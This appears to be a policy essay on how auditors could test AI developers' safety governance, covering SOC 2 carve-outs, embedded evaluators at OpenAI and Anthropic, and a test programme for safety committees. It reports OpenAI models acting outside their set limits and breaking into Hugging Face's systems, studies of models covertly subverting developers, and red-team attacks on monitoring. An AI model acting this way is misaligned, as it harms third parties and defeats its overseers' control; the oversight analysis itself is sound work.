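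OpenAI and Anthropic have both been through SOC 2 examinations. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a SOC 2 report on its products, and Anthropic's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification* describes the systems that run Claude as SOC 2-assessed. But none of SOC 2's five categories covers whether a model is too dangerous to release, so these reports are not evidence about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

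### Two ways to treat an outside organisation

For a controls report, the company's managers describe the system and its controls and sign a statement that the description is fair. The auditor then tests the controls and gives an opinion. A type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, normally at least six months, and lists the auditor's tests and results.

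If an outside organisation does part of the work, the managers choose between two methods. Under the carve-out method, they describe its work but leave out its controls, and the auditor doesn't test those controls. Under the inclusive method, they also describe its controls, and the auditor tests them.

Managers must disclose an outside organisation's role whether or not the audit covers it. Under the PCAOB's *AU Section 9324*, an older interpretation that is no longer current, an auditor might have to give a qualified or even an adverse opinion if managers did not disclose an outside organisation that did significant work. Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) explains that under the AICPA's updated guide, a company cannot mark a criterion "not applicable" just because a third party does everything needed to meet it. The company must explain how it meets the criterion through the third party.

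METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has a carve-out report of its own. Its *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a type 1 report on its testing platform, which AWS hosts. In the report's description of the platform, METR assumes that AWS keeps the data centres physically secure and handles the destruction of old hardware. Accountants call these complementary controls. The auditor, Insight Assurance, evaluated neither, and its opinion on METR's controls holds only "if the subservice organization [AWS] applied the complementary controls" METR assumed.

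Under the carve-out method, the audit still covers how the company monitors the outside organisation. METR, for example, reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year. In a type 2 report, an auditor would check that METR had done this.

A reader who wants to know about the data centres has to go to AWS, which lets customers download its reports from a portal. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* warns that companies often describe complementary controls vaguely, which makes it hard for readers to work out what else they need. Where no report exists, the PCAOB interpretation suggested that a customer's auditor could request the information through the company, ask for an auditor to do the necessary tests, or visit the outside organisation and do them itself.

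The dates may not match either. Insight Assurance signed its report on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date it had examined, and METR disclosed that it had changed its main evaluation software in the meantime. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must ask about important events up to the date of its report, but can't test less this year because last year's results were good. AWS's *SOC FAQs* describes issuing SOC 2 reports twice a year, each covering 12 months, so that the periods overlap. Managers can also write a bridge letter telling customers that nothing important has changed since the period covered by the last report. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* page refers customers to the letters it issues for its SOC 2 reports. A bridge letter rests only on the managers' word, which may be enough for the locks on a data centre. A foundation could write one confirming that its committee still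 had the same members and powers, but the letter wouldn't show how the committee had handled a particular model since the last report.

### A hypothetical release rule

Under a hypothetical developer's safety policy, the foundation's committee must review every frontier model before release. The developer releases six frontier models in 2028. The foundation won't open its files, so the developer chooses the carve-out method and hires an auditor to write a type 2 report on the year.

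ISAE 3402 allows an auditor to examine every instance of a control that operates only a few times a year, so this auditor looks at all six releases. Its report would describe roughly these tests:

- It compared the developer's deployment log with the list of reviews, to make sure that no seventh model had gone out without one.
- It confirmed that the developer had sent the committee a file on each model, and compared the figures in the file with the original test results.
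- It confirmed that an approval had come back from someone entitled to give it.
- It checked that the developer had not released the model until the approval arrived.

The comparison with the original results is probably the most valuable of these. When a control consists of somebody reading a report, the auditor may also need to test whether the report is accurate, and it can do this with the developer's own records alone. If the file on the fourth model gave its refusal rate for dangerous biology questions as 98%, but the original results showed 89%, the auditor would have to disclose the error even if it concluded that the control had worked overall.

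For the fifth model, the developer sent the committee a 340-page file at 4 p.m. on a Thursday and received approval at 9 a.m. on Friday. In a carve-out report, the auditor would count this as a success because the developer sent the file and waited for approval before the release. The auditor would not have tested most of what the public wants to know about the committee: whether its members understood the file, had time to read it, and were independent enough to refuse. Those would appear in the report as complementary controls, in a sentence saying that the developer assumes the committee has the time, knowledge and independence to assess each model.

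The auditor should at least print the two times, which come from the developer's records and are 17 hours apart, so that readers can draw their own conclusions.

Monitoring doesn't help much here either. METR can read AWS's report and switch suppliers if the report is bad, but a developer can't replace its foundation, and it would be odd for a company to evaluate the committee that is supposed to restrain it. A carve-out report on this developer would therefore give readers less confidence in the committee than METR's report gives them in AWS.

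### What the inclusive version would need

With the foundation's consent, the same auditor could also review the committee's minutes, papers and declarations of interest, and interview its members. Under ISAE 3402, a manual control counts as effective only if the people who carry it out have "the appropriate competence and authority". The audit would then cover whether the members could understand a 340-page file.

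SOC 2 auditors already deal with a simple form of this question. One criterion in METR's report is that the board is independent of management and oversees the company's controls. METR lists three controls to meet it: senior managers brief the board at least once a year, the board has enough expertise in information security, and some directors are independent. A committee that can halt a release needs much more than an annual briefing, but the criterion would be a reasonable starting point.

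Besides opening its files, the foundation would need to accept responsibility for describing its own controls and have a reasonable basis for stating that they work. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the outside organisation's managers sign this statement, which appears in the report after the company's own, and also sign letters of representation to the auditor. The developer can't sign for the foundation's managers because it didn't design the committee and doesn't know what happens in its meetings.

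The IAASB considers the inclusive method generally feasible only if the two organisations are related or their contract provides for it. OpenAI and its foundation are related, but OpenAI can't order the foundation to cooperate, so a contract clause would be more dependable.

Even a foundation that has signed might hold back the minutes on one of the six models, perhaps on its lawyers' advice. Under ISAE 3402, an auditor who can't test a sampled item in any way must treat it as a failure. The same rule would be sensible here, because otherwise a foundation could improve its results by withholding the worst file.

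### When leaving the committee out goes too far

Schneider Downs suggests that a carve-out may be appropriate when the outside organisation won't commit to taking part. But refusal can't be enough by itself, or any foundation could keep its committee out of the audit by saying no. Before accepting a job under ISAE 3402, an auditor must decide that the scope won't be so limited that the report is unlikely to be useful.

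A rough way to apply this is to cross out the excluded organisation and see what the report still covers. Without AWS, METR's report still covers who can log in to the platform, who approves changes to the software and how quickly departing staff lose access. Without the committee, the hypothetical report covers whether files were delivered and approvals received. This would support a smaller claim, that no frontier model is released until the committee has sent an approval. I see no problem with the carve-out if the developer accepts that claim. But if it insists on the word "review", its claim depends on the control the auditor didn't test, and a clean conclusion would be wrong.

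The reason for the exclusion matters too. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, hiring an auditor to report only on a company's balance sheet is not a scope limitation as long as the auditor has access to all the information underlying the balance sheet. A scope limitation arises when the auditor can't get evidence it needs for its conclusion. So a developer could turn an awkward report into a clean one by hiring the auditor for a narrower job, even though the same evidence is missing. An auditor can resist this by refusing jobs too narrow to be useful. The Illinois law also helps, because the developer can't change the question the statute requires the auditor to answer.

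Some developers might try to narrow the audit partway through. The IAASB accepts a switch from the inclusive method to a carve-out if the company can't arrange access to the outside organisation, but it doesn't accept dropping a subject because the auditor is likely to criticise it. The two reasons can be hard to tell apart. If the foundation withdraws its consent a week after the auditor asks about the 17-hour approval, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the developer's board, the auditor should find out who decided to withdraw it and why.

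### Qualify, disclaim or withdraw

An auditor who can't give a clean conclusion has several choices. The table applies the accounting rules to the hypothetical developer.

| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The developer claims only that it waits for an approval, and the report states that the auditor did not examine the committee | Clean conclusion on the smaller claim |
| The audit covers the developer's whole safety policy, and the foundation withholds evidence about the committee's reviews | Qualified conclusion: the policy worked, except for possible failures in the reviews |
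| The audit is mainly about the committee's reviews, and the foundation withholds the evidence | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion |
| The developer itself blocks access to important evidence | Ordinarily a disclaimer |
| The developer agrees to the audit, then refuses to sign the statement about its own controls | Withdrawal, or a disclaimer if the law forbids withdrawal |
| The log shows that a model went out before its approval | A finding about the control, which may lead to a qualified or adverse conclusion |

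Whether an auditor should qualify an opinion or disclaim one depends on how much the missing evidence could change the conclusion. The PCAOB ordinarily expects a disclaimer when the client significantly restricts the audit's scope, presumably because clients often withhold evidence that would count against them.

A qualified opinion has to refer to what might be wrong, not just to the auditor's lack of access. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor couldn't obtain audited accounts for a foreign affiliate in which the company had invested, so the opinion makes an exception for any adjustments the auditor might have found necessary if it had seen the evidence. An auditor that couldn't examine the committee's reviews could similarly write that the developer followed its release policy, "except for any failures in the committee's reviews that we might have found had we been able to examine them".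 If it wrote "except for the limits on our access", readers would learn that it couldn't see everything, but not that the reviews might have been worthless.

In a disclaimer, the auditor should normally not list the tests it performed. The IAASB is concerned that a long list might overshadow the disclaimer. Illinois law requires the report to describe the information reviewed, so an auditor there couldn't follow this advice completely and should put the disclaimer first.

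When an auditor has a choice, publishing a disclaimer is usually more useful than withdrawing. The public may learn the least from a withdrawal, even though it sounds like the toughest response, because confidentiality terms may keep the auditor from explaining why it left. The developer then looks for a more accommodating firm.

### Do readers notice what is missing?

Critics of carve-outs can fairly object that many people will never read the exclusion and will assume that the independent auditor's examination of the developer's safety governance included the committee. Direct evidence on how people read these reports is scarce, but the accounting profession's rules suggest that accountants share the worry. The PCAOB forbids auditors to introduce a qualification with "subject to", which it considers "not clear or forceful enough". It also bans wording that makes an opinion depend on a note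 to the accounts, because readers are likely to misunderstand such wording.

Accountants also restrict who should use a SOC 2 report. METR's is only for customers, business partners, regulators and others who understand, among other things, how complementary controls work. For general readers, the AICPA has a separate report on a company's whole cybersecurity programme. According to the U.S. Department of Labor comparison, the description in that report must cover all the programme's controls, including those third parties carry out. An Illinois audit report will be public, so its readers will be more like these general readers. This is a good argument against copying the SOC 2 carve-out unchanged.

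That argument is weaker against narrow reports in general. If the foundation won't cooperate, the auditor can't honestly produce a broad report. The realistic alternatives are no report, or one that describes the committee in favorable but general terms and lets readers assume somebody checked it. With a narrow report, a regulator or a journalist at least knows which records nobody has examined.

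The auditor has to state the exclusion where readers will see it, preferably in the same sentence as the conclusion: "The developer received the committee's approval before all six releases, but we did not examine how the committee reached its decisions." The developer's press office would be tempted to quote only the first half. The auditor's contract can forbid that, and a misleading partial quotation might also break the Illinois ban on misleading statements.

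## Using reports by AI assessors who each examined one part

An auditor that leaves the foundation out of its audit can still use reports by other outside assessors who have worked inside the developer. These assessors examine particular models or safeguards, within a scope they agree with the company. Their reports could save the main auditor months of work, as long as the auditor states clearly how little of the developer each one covers.

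OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping that promise.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and hardware at Anthropic, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because the assessors may also work for other companies.

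Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Assessors in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

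Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure, and that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He is right about the numbers, but the legal difference probably matters more, because METR works under a contract and lacks the regulatory powers of a bank examiner.

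### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. thezvi quotes the published terms at length.

Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. It will assess claims that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

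The table compares these arrangements with the two at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Staff and records | Publication | Money and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Started by October 2026 | Roughly those open to Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions | Anthropic's stated rule: no equity, no financial or operational dependence |
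| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | One review, possibly more later | Limited to a narrow scope | Needs approval | Same rule |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months, six people | Code, training data and results; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; the two have done research together |
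| METR at OpenAI | One training run | A second assessment awaits agreement on scope | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR also assesses Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, test results and safety documents; approved researchers | Nothing on models used only internally | OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
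| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training and model internals | Findings appear as work proceeds | "Deep access" to models and systems | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion |

None of these published scopes includes OpenAI's SSC, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's LTBT or either company's board. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

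Two of the arrangements could touch on the subject. METR's freedom to publish on Anthropic's "practices" might extend to how staff report dangers to the directors. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how test results inform release decisions. The SSC's power applies to those decisions, although Transluce would see them from the company's side.

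### How METR judged Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The longest argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns misalignment and has eight claims. Roughly, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack the ability to do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if such misalignment existed.

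Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and the older terms let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither.

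Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A main auditor who had read only the public report would have overrated the monitoring without being able to tell.

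The reason for METR's agreement matters as much as the agreement. The risk was low mainly because the July models couldn't do enough damage, so if Anthropic trains a much more capable model in January, almost none of METR's confidence carries over. If the risk had been low because the safeguards were strong, the auditor could test whether the same safeguards still worked and carry some of that confidence forward.

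METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about models automating research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

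Anthropic had shared extra non-public material for the May review. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but were much less able to check whether that evidence was accurate or complete. A company can leave evidence out by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its models had got into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts only while gathering material to share with METR.

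### Could a main auditor rely on these reports?

The assessors have not applied the criteria that a governance auditor needs. METR asks how large a risk is and whether the developer has shown it to be that size. Transluce asks whether a set of tests is good enough. Illinois will want to know whether the developer complied with its published framework. A developer can comply fully with a poor framework, and it can breach a good one without creating much danger, so METR's opinion that the risk was low is not evidence of compliance. METR's criticism of the monitoring might be evidence of a breach if the framework promises monitoring of a certain standard.

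The assessments also cover different periods. METR's October review concerned models as of July, while its work at OpenAI concerns a single training run. An auditor reporting on a calendar year would have to list the models in use that year and mark which ones somebody had assessed. Assessors can examine several developers over the same period, as METR did at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If assessors and auditors agreed on periods in advance, auditors would have fewer gaps to fill.

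METR looks strong on independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it easier for METR to stop working with any one developer. But the developers choose who assesses them, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable.

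An assessor that works repeatedly for one developer may end up reviewing the results of its own advice, which financial auditors call a self-review threat. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claims about its monitoring. The earlier work gave METR valuable experience, but if Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses on METR's advice, METR would partly have been judging its own solution. The main auditor should ask what advice each assessor gave and whether the same people later assessed the result.

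Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It will help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and thezvi thought the arrangement resembled contract work. An auditor could use Goodfire's technical findings after checking them, but shouldn't cite them as an independent opinion on OpenAI.

An auditor may find it easier than the public to see the evidence behind an assessor's conclusions. METR's largest study at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, measured how much AI was speeding up AI research there. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

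METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much can depend on that judgement. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The second point would matter to an auditor testing whether Anthropic followed its own policy, because crossing a threshold usually obliges a company to act. A plausible crossing isn't enough evidence to report a breach, so the auditor would need the figures.

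Anthropic redacted those figures to keep them from competitors, but it still has them and could show them to its own auditor under a confidentiality agreement. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which an auditor could use as a list of documents to request. METR's own notes would be harder to get. Its embedded team works under binding agreements and can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, so Anthropic would presumably have to consent.

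The auditor should also read the contract behind each report, because knowing that METR reviewed something tells an auditor very little about how free METR was to object. According to the October announcement, Anthropic can demand only narrow redactions, but under the terms described in METR's November assessment, it could redact any non-public information. METR therefore published reports on Anthropic two weeks apart under noticeably different terms, possibly because the November assessment had begun in August.

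### Apollo's rule on what employees say

Apollo has agreed to an unusual restriction at OpenAI. It can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for nine days in January because it was slowing down an experiment. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If the records show it, Apollo can publish the finding without OpenAI's agreement, subject to the usual redactions. If nobody kept the records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish it. Otherwise, readers learn only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something.

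The rule is defensible. Employees misremember, exaggerate or know only part of a story, and careful auditors also try to confirm what they hear in interviews. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

But an auditor normally decides for itself when it has enough evidence. Under Apollo's rule, even if three engineers separately described the same nine days, Apollo couldn't publish their account on its own judgement unless their separate descriptions counted as establishing it independently. The contract should specify whether they do.

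Because of the rule, a main auditor should treat a fact that OpenAI has attested to as a statement by the company's management, even when it appears in an outsider's report, and give it about as much weight as a letter from management. The auditor also can't infer that no employee raised a problem just because the report doesn't mention it. Before relying on the report, the auditor should ask OpenAI to let Apollo disclose how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined and what they concerned.

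For Apollo's present subject, the damage may be modest, because training runs leave plenty of records. The same rule would do much more damage to an assessment of the SSC. A manager might tell staff in a corridor not to mention a worrying result to the committee. The only evidence would then be what the staff remembered, and the manager's employer would decide whether to confirm it.

### The dispute over access

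OpenAI's critics think the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the scopes were very narrow, that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message one another. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

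OpenAI has wide grounds for withholding material from Apollo, including security, intellectual property and technical difficulty. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can suggest people to interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

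Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he knew the arrangements firsthand.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

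OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, but that doesn't explain why the access it is giving is so much narrower than what Anthropic had given METR a month earlier. The critics have the better argument about the promise, though OpenAI has a stronger defence of the assessments themselves. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs training data, saved versions of the model and the rewards the model received, all of which OpenAI has agreed to provide. Access to staff Slack messages would help Apollo notice things it hadn't thought to ask about. For a governance audit, that access would be close to essential, since the messages may show who wanted to delay a launch, who objected and whether anyone told the committee.

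### Good reports on models, no answer about the committee

Suppose that by spring 2027 all four assessors have given OpenAI good reports. Apollo finds no sign of subversion, METR finds nothing serious that the monitors missed, Transluce judges the tests thorough, and Goodfire has helped to fix a fault in training. On 1 April those tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through a serious cyberattack. The SSC tells the company to hold the model back until it has better safeguards, but the company releases it three days later without them.

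All four reports would still be correct. Conversely, the assessors might find serious faults everywhere, and the SSC might read their reports and halt the release, and the company might obey. The governance would then have worked as intended, even though the models were in a poor state.

For the SSC to stop a dangerous release, several things have to go right in turn:

1. The company's tests reveal the danger.
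2. Staff give the committee an accurate account of the results in time.
3. The committee understands them and decides to act.
4. The company does what the committee requires.

OpenAI's four assessors work almost entirely on the first step. A fifth, equally good assessor of models would make a main auditor more confident about that step but not about the others. An auditor that was 99% sure of the first step and knew nothing about the rest could be at most 99% confident in the whole sequence, and the true figure might be far lower.

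An auditor can still use an assessor's findings to investigate the later steps. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities. The auditor could ask OpenAI when it told the SSC about them, what the SSC required and when engineers finished the repairs. A two-month delay in telling the SSC, for example, would be evidence about OpenAI's governance, even though the technical report did not cover governance.

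At Anthropic, the auditor could ask the board's safety and risk committee similar questions about METR's doubts over monitoring. The trustees have a more direct option. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, noted that the LTBT may request an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so. The trustees may have been satisfied with METR's existing reviews. If they do request an external review, they could ask the reviewer to cover what Anthropic told its directors about the risks. The company's auditor could then compare the request with Anthropic's response.

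## Testing directly whether a safety committee's powers work

If the foundation gives the auditor access, the auditor can read the committee's minutes and interview its members instead of inferring what the committee did from the company's side of the correspondence. The auditor can also trace a warning from the engineer who noticed the problem to the committee's vote, or to the point where someone stopped passing it on.

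Auditors have some experience judging boards. The PCAOB expects an auditor reporting on a listed company's financial controls to consider how well the board's audit committee oversees them, and it treats ineffective oversight as a sign of a serious weakness. The UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to review their own and their committees' performance every year, and asks larger listed companies to have an outsider run the review at least every three years. These reviews usually rely on questionnaires and interviews with directors, so they mostly show whether the directors think the committee works.

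A board's papers can omit safety problems that managers know about. In 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's claim against the directors go ahead. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming test results over several years, but the directors had heard some favourable reports on food safety and the board's minutes gave no sign that anyone had told them about the results. An auditor who read only the board's papers would have found little cause for concern. The test results were in the factories' files, so a safety auditor should start from the equivalent files at the developer.

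### A test programme

The programme below assumes full access to the foundation and the company, and a report covering one year.

| Subject | Claim | Records | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The committee can stop a release, even one the company's own thresholds allow | Contract behind the approval right; the foundation board's written consent; voting rules | Put the same scenarios to each organisation's lawyers separately | The lawyers disagree, or the company may launch while the committee is still deciding |
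| Flow of information | The committee hears of serious dangers in time to act | Alerts, incident tickets, staff emails, briefings with delivery times | Start from incidents and follow each one upwards | A serious incident never arrived, or arrived after the decision it should have affected |
| Staff and expertise | Members can understand and challenge what they read | Hours worked, staff list, budget, questions sent to the company | Ask each member alone to explain the main danger in one file | Nobody can, or every paper came from the team seeking approval |
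| Independence | Members have no stake in the answer | Declarations of interest, shareholdings, other posts, abstentions | Compare declarations with the company's customers, suppliers and investors; recount votes without conflicted members | An undeclared interest, or a result that depended on a conflicted vote |
| Decisions | The committee made a reasoned decision on every release that needed one | Deployment log, developer's files, minutes | Trace every release to a decision and every decision to a release | A missing or late decision, or no recorded reasons |
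| Enforcement | The company does what the committee requires | The committee's requirements, engineering records, live settings | Check each requirement in the running system | A launch during a hold, or a safeguard that staff later switched off |

The same programme would work for Anthropic's trust, but the auditor would start from a different list. The trustees don't approve releases, so the auditor would trace elections of directors, the notices the company owed the trustees, and the trustees' requests for information.

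The auditor should give the lawyers scenarios in which the committee's authority is unclear. Can the committee stop the company from using a model internally? Can it withdraw a model that is already on sale? Who decides if the company says a problem is about product quality, and so outside the committee's authority? In an interview that Fortune (2025) carried, Kolter took a broad view of what the committee covers, including chatbots that harm people's mental health as well as weapons of mass destruction. If the company's lawyers take a narrower view, the auditor should report the disagreement before a real case arises.

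An auditor can learn little from past cases about a power the committee rarely uses, so the auditor could also run a drill. At 10 a.m. the auditor gives the chair a fictional test result and says the launch is at 6 p.m. One senior person in each organisation knows about the drill in advance, and the company sets up a dummy model to launch. The auditor records how long it takes to gather enough members for a valid vote, whom they call at the company, and whether that person can stop the launch system. This could reveal problems that nobody would find by reading the contract. For example, the committee might vote by 4 p.m. to stop the launch, then find that the only engineer who can block it reports to the manager who wants to go ahead.

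### Tracing releases in both directions

An auditor of a safety committee needs to check records in two directions, as financial auditors do. Financial auditors trace a company's shipments to its sales ledger to find sales that nobody recorded, and trace ledger entries back to shipments to find sales that never happened.

Suppose the developer's log lists 14 launches in a year, and the committee's minutes record 11 approvals and one refusal. The auditor first checks each launch against the minutes. Eleven were approved, two were minor updates exempt under the rules, and one has no recorded decision. The auditor then checks each decision against the log and finds that the refused model isn't there, which suggests that the company obeyed. But the refused model's test results are identical to those of the launch with no decision. The company had renamed the model and launched it six weeks later.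 An auditor who checked in only one direction would have missed this, finding either some missing paperwork or a refusal that seemed to have worked.

For each match, the auditor should also check that the company released the same version of the model that the committee approved, because developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. The auditor can compare the two versions using hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor also needs to check the log against another source, such as billing records or the list of models that customers can choose from.

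It is hard to say which OpenAI launches belong on the list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews for research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. It adds that OpenAI's decisions "may be" reviewed with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. Because "may be" is too vague to test, an auditor would need the internal rule that determines which decisions go to the committee. If there is no such rule, that is a finding about design.

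Even a perfect trace of releases would have missed OpenAI's worst known failure, the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release.

### What Kolter's testimony proves

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its power is testimony from its chair, Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 12 May 2026, he testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, rates OpenAI "compliant" with the clause that lets the committee halt releases.

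Kolter was under oath and is better placed than almost anyone to know what the committee has done. His testimony is good evidence that it has done more than receive briefings, but much weaker evidence that it stops the models it should.

Two delays would suggest a strict committee if there were five releases and a relaxed one if there were fifty, but the quoted testimony doesn't give the total. Even with a total, an auditor would have to trace every release to find out whether a third model needed a delay and didn't get one.

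The public also doesn't know when or why the committee made the two requests. It might have seen a dangerous capability or been waiting for missing test results. If both requests came before October 2025, they are evidence about the committee under the old structure, which would still be useful because the restructuring agreements define the committee's powers partly by earlier practice.

The effect of the requests is just as uncertain. Suppose the committee asked on 3 March for a delay to a launch originally planned for 10 March. If the company had already moved the launch to 24 March in its project tracker because of a billing fault, it gave up nothing by agreeing, and the request may have changed nothing. For each of the two delays, the auditor should compare the launch date planned just before the request with the actual launch date, and find out what engineers changed between the request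 and the launch.

Two cases without pushback are weak evidence that the company would comply in general. A company that resisted half of all such requests would still accept two in a row a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). It might also accept cheap delays but resist an expensive one. Kolter also said "requested", whereas the agreements let the committee require a halt, so these cases don't show that the company would obey an order it disliked.

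OpenAI itself has since held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. An auditor should ask who made that decision. If staff stopped the model before the SSC saw it, the case is evidence that the company's internal controls worked, but not evidence about the committee.

### When staff saw warning signs, and what the committee heard

The Hugging Face incident is the best available case for testing the flow of information, because OpenAI has published so many of the dates. The following come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Not For Private Gain:

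- In late May 2026, an internal team saw models acting outside the limits set for them.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen in May.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed.
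- On 19 July, another alert led to an investigation, and on 20 July staff connected OpenAI's models to the breach that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

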